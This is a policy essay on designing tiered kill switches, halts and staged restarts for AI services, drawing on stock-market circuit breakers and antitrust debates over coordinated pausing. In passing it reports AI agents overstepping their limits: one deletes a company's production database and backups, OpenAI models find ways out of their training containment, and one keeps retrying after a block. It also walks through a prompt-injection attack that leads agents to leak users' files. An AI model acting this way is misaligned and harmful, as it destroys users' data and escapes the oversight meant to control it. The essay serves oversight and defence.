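The tiers of a market-wide halt depend only on how far the market has fallen. A 13 percent fall is worse than a 7 percent fall and normally comes after it, so exchanges can start with a mild response and keep the harshest for last. Damage from an AI service may not build up this way. An agent can go straight from ordinary work to breaking into a hospital's network, so a provider needs to be able to start at any tier rather than lose time on its mildest measure.

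Tiers based on scope fit AI better. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which halts a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft says an operator would stop one request if one call went wrong, and one agent if its behaviour was wrong throughout. On most platforms, it says, the only option is to shut down the software that runs all the agents, including the healthy ones. MuleSoft offers no results from real incidents to support these claims.

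Its argument for narrow stops is a good one, though. Operators hesitate to use an emergency switch when the evidence is unclear, and a stop that is cheap and easy to reverse gives them less reason to wait. Suppose a faulty agent would do $10,000 of damage while staff investigated. If stopping it costs $100 in lost work, stopping makes sense once the chance of a fault exceeds 1 percent. If the only switch stops every agent in the company, at a cost of $5,000, the chance has to exceed 50 percent. (These figures are invented.)

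MuleSoft's advertising plays down the product's limits. The product can flag a suspicious agent automatically, but it quarantines the agent only after a person has reviewed the case, according to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*. It also works only on gateways that customers run themselves, and blocks an agent only at the access points where the customer has installed it. It can therefore close every path, as MuleSoft claims, only if the customer has covered them all. An agent with a separate password for a database could presumably still use that database.

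A rival product can act without a person. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a control for cases where something repeatedly triggers an agent. Customers set the thresholds, receive a series of warnings, and decide whether the switch only monitors or also enforces the limit. Automatic enforcement suits this problem because a computer can count repeated runs. MuleSoft's product looks for data leaks and malicious instructions, which are harder to recognise, so its flags are more often doubtful.

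Providers also need to leave room between tiers, as China's closely spaced thresholds showed in 2016. With AI, the first restriction can push an agent's flag count towards the next tier, because an agent that keeps retrying after a block, as Mythos 5 did, can add a flag with each attempt.

### What waiting can repair

A few AI faults may end by themselves, as a shortage of buyers in a stock market can. If agents are reacting to one another's messages, or programs are flooding a service with repeated requests, a short pause may break the cycle, provided they don't all resume at the same moment. But a jailbreak works just as well after a 15-minute pause, and if the length of the pause is published, an attacker knows when to come back.

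A time limit on an AI restriction is useful because it forces somebody to decide whether to keep it. A mild restriction could end after a set number of hours unless a named manager renewed it and wrote down why. That would protect customers from a provider that forgot to lift the restriction or kept it for an unrelated reason. A severe restriction shouldn't end automatically while the investigation is unfinished, so its deadline should trigger a review by someone who wasn't involved in the original decision.

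A pause can't undo harm that has already happened. Exchanges could at least cancel many of the worst trades after the 2010 flash crash, because money and shares can go back to their owners. ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, told a conference in May that an agent with too much access had deleted a company's entire production database in nine seconds, including customer records, reservations and every backup (Fortune, 2026). No person could have reviewed a flag in that time. MuleSoft promises that one command will return a stopped agent to its exact earlier state, but that wouldn't restore files the agent had deleted.

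The best response is to set limits on what an agent can do before it starts work. The company could have kept backups that the agent's login couldn't reach, or delayed large deletions by an hour. Stops suit harm that accumulates, as in the Hugging Face breach, where a stop on the first day would have prevented most of what followed.

### Reopening in stages

A reopening auction tests whether a market is ready to trade, because it can set a price only if enough buyers and sellers have come back. An AI service has no price to set, but its provider can still test a small part of the service before reopening the rest.

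The invented provider from the discussion of triggers has 50 million sessions a day and normally 4 flags per million. After a repair, it restores full service to a random 5 percent of sessions for six hours. Those 625,000 sessions should produce about 2.5 flags if the repair worked and 12.5 if flags are still at five times the normal rate. If the provider goes further only when it sees six flags or fewer, the same Poisson formula as before shows that a successful repair passes 98.6 percent of the time and a failed one 3.5 percent. The provider could then move to 25 percent of sessions and later to all of them, testing each time. Real flags come in clusters, so a provider would have to set the limit from its own records.

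Someone planning to misuse the model might also wait until everyone was back. The provider therefore has to test the repaired service by attacking it. Repeating the original attack isn't enough, since OpenAI's agents found a second way out in July after the company had blocked the first. After OpenAI paused some internal work in September, it set a broader condition for restarting. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network and complete additional attack tests. By late October it had resumed training, after strengthening its containment and using its strongest models to look for ways out, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

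These tests concerned OpenAI's own research, where a delay mostly hurts the company itself. With a public service, customers lose money every day the model is off, and both the provider and its critics have reasons to interpret the standard in their own favor. The provider should write the restart test and name who will run it before an emergency. Nasdaq makes a firm explain what triggered its kill switch and why trading is safe again. An AI provider could give a similar explanation to an outside evaluator, who would try to prove it wrong.

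### The duty to stop, and practising it

The market access rule can rely on brokers because they see all the orders they pass on. With AI agents, no single company sees everything the agent does. The model provider sees the requests and answers, but a different company may have given the agent its passwords, payment limit and file access. That company can often see the consequences sooner than the provider and can stop the agent without affecting anyone else.

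The duty to stop an AI system could fall on whoever grants access. The model's supplier would have to be able to cut off an account or a model, and whoever gives an agent a login would have to be able to cancel that login. Both would have to act when their own limits were breached, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act mainly requires companies to be ready for an order. The UK AI Security Institute did not need to wait for OpenAI to step in when it was running an OpenAI model in a hacking test in July 2026. OpenAI reported that the institute contained the model's unapproved activity within about an hour of detecting it.

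Broker rules are a weaker model for checking AI requests. A broker can add up dollars and shares, but an AI company may not be able to tell whether a request to find weaknesses in a program comes from a criminal or from the program's owner. A duty to stop activity automatically would work best for things that companies can count, such as payments, deletions, messages and newly created agents. For the rest, the law could require reasonable monitoring. Regulators would also have to examine the limits companies set, as Merrill Lynch's useless order limits show.

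The exchanges' yearly drills carry over with the least change, because people rarely use a kill switch and small changes elsewhere can break it. Suppose a kill switch has a 5 percent chance of breaking each month and nobody notices until they use it. If staff test and repair it once a year, the chance that it is broken when an emergency occurs at a random time is about 25 percent. If they do so every month, the chance is about 2.5 percent. An automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed in September, and the training run continued for two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

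MuleSoft advises its customers to practise stopping and restoring an agent that isn't doing real work, so that they have done both before a real emergency. A provider's drill would also have to include some customers. The provider could withdraw a model from volunteers for ten minutes and check whether their software switched to an older version as intended.

### When users can go elsewhere

Users of an AI service can move to a competitor during a stop, much as sellers move to whichever market stays open. If a bad update to one model caused the stop, switching lets customers keep working and reduces the damage the stop does. But if several models share a dangerous ability, the people misusing it can switch as easily as everyone else. By Anthropic's account, the exploit that apparently prompted the June order involved such a shared ability.

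Suppose a provider that handles 40 percent of all agent work stops its agents, and three quarters of that work moves to competitors. Total agent activity falls by only 10 percent, while the competitors' load rises by half. The competitors might then have to restrict their own customers to keep their servers working.

Joint action therefore makes most sense for a danger that several providers share. Each provider could act alone but has strong reasons not to. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point to competition between the companies and to a White House that doesn't want to lose the US lead over China. They were writing about slowing the development of new models, but a company that throttled a popular service alone would face similar pressure and would lose customers the same day.

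Even if every provider acted together, people could still run downloadable models on their own machines. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match its models' hacking abilities soon. A throttle could still delay people who lack the skill or equipment to run a large model. Many people with the skill rent their servers from cloud companies, which could also have a duty to cut off a dangerous customer.

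In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made the more drastic proposal that AI chips should work only with a valid licence, Axios reported. The countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build this in, and the requirement wouldn't affect chips already sold. For now, a throttle is most useful while the models behind private services can do things that downloadable models can't.

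### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that AI developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work on it and tell the others, who would pause related work. The developers would study the danger, add protections, and resume only after meeting a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett described four versions: a voluntary one that relied on public pressure, one based on an agreement signed by developers, one with a shared auditor, and one required by law.

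Like a market-wide halt, the proposal had a predefined trigger, simultaneous action and a restart test. But it mainly concerned research and development, and its trigger was a failed test rather than damage in progress. It could also have put participants in legal trouble.

US antitrust law is hostile to agreements between competitors to produce less, because scarcity usually raises prices. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists restrictions on output among the concerns that AI safety agreements raise, and argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage companies from cooperating. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent courts and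 agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

The exchanges' halts are also agreements among competitors to stop doing business, but they follow written rules, approved in public by the SEC, that set a fixed trigger and a short duration. No agency has the SEC's role for AI services.

The question became practical in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone deliberately. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development of their models. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, making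 subscriptions less valuable.

According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the suit relies largely on an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and his rivals' same-day public replies. Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin.

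AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since the companies that would write the rules already lead the market. Most antitrust experts in the Chamber's survey opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than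 the debate over an exemption implies.

A narrow plan for services already in use would probably be easier to defend than a general slowdown. It could name one kind of danger and pause only the affected tool, with the pause ending after a few days unless an outside body agreed to extend it. Companies could also warn each other about a new attack and each decide how to respond. It might be safer still for companies to publish matching rules without any agreement between them, but the September lawsuit shows that even public statements can lead to a legal claim.

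Developers have announced no joint commitment to pause deployed services. On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its terms: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings could produce a rule on joint pauses, but the reported terms don't include one. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

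Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which proposed something like FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator. The body would test models before release. Stopping them afterwards would be an additional duty, and the body would need a regulator above it, as FINRA has the SEC, to answer the charge that rivals were restricting one another.

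### A ladder for one service

A provider can set its own tiers without anyone else's agreement. The tiers below are for the same invented provider. The first threshold, 9.6 flags per million sessions, corresponds to 20 flags in an hour of normal traffic.

| Step | Trigger | Duration | Exempt users | Restart test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow new agent sessions | 9.6 flags per million sessions in one hour | Up to 12 hours, unless a named manager renews it | Registered essential services | Three hours in a row at or below 5.8 flags per million |
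| Disable one tool | Staff reproduce a harmful technique that needs the tool | 24 hours, renewable with written reasons | Essential services where a person approves each use | The technique and close variants fail, then 5 percent of sessions get the tool back |
| Suspend some accounts | One severe act, or evidence of a stolen key | Until a review, which must begin within four hours | None, but an essential service gets a new key | The owner explains the cause and replaces its keys |
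| Stop the model | Severe harm through unrelated accounts that narrower steps can't contain | 72 hours, then an outside review | Essential services move to an older model | Outside evaluators can't reproduce the harm, then the model returns in stages |

Only the first step starts automatically when a count reaches a set limit. It affects many people mildly, while the third step affects few people severely, so the provider doesn't have to take the steps in order.

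Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions that make agents send their users' files to a stranger. At 2:10 a.m. the flag rate passes 9.6 per million, and the provider's system starts admitting new agent sessions more slowly. Agents already at work continue, because stopping them halfway could leave a payment or a software update unfinished. Some of them may keep leaking files, so staff can't treat the slowdown as a solution. At 2:40 they reproduce the attack and disable web browsing for all agents, including those already running. Users can still have the model write, calculate and answer questions. If the same instructions also worked by email or in a document, disabling browsing would not contain the attack, and staff would have to consider stopping the model.

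Deciding who is exempt may be harder than setting the thresholds. A market halt applies to everyone, since few people are harmed by being unable to sell shares for 15 minutes. But a hospital or a team defending a power company against hackers may need the model most during an emergency. ServiceNow argues that the response to a faulty agent should depend partly on the business process it supports (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*). A model provider often can't tell which process that is. It knows that an account belongs to a hospital, but not whether a request comes from the emergency department or the billing office.

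Hospitals would therefore have to register their essential uses beforehand and keep separate keys for them. Those keys would be especially valuable to thieves. The provider could reduce the risk by capping each exempt key at its normal volume, monitoring all of its sessions, and blocking tools the service doesn't need. The provider should still be able to suspend any exempt key that is stolen. Hospitals would also need a way to work without the model, since it could fail for ordinary reasons.

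Customers might also hurry to finish their work if they saw a limit coming, much as investors may sell faster near a halt, but their rush could hide a problem instead of setting off a halt. Suppose an attack adds 12 flags to the usual 8.3 in an hour, which brings the rate to 9.8 per million sessions and starts the slowdown. If honest customers doubled their use in the same hour, their sessions would produce about 16.7 flags, and the attack would bring the total to 28.7. The rate would then be only 6.9 per million, and the slowdown would not start. The provider could keep the current count private and limit how fast each customer's use can grow, as Anthropic's ramp limits already do. It could also compare the number of flags with the number expected at that volume. Here it would expect about 17, and 28 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one hour in a hundred.
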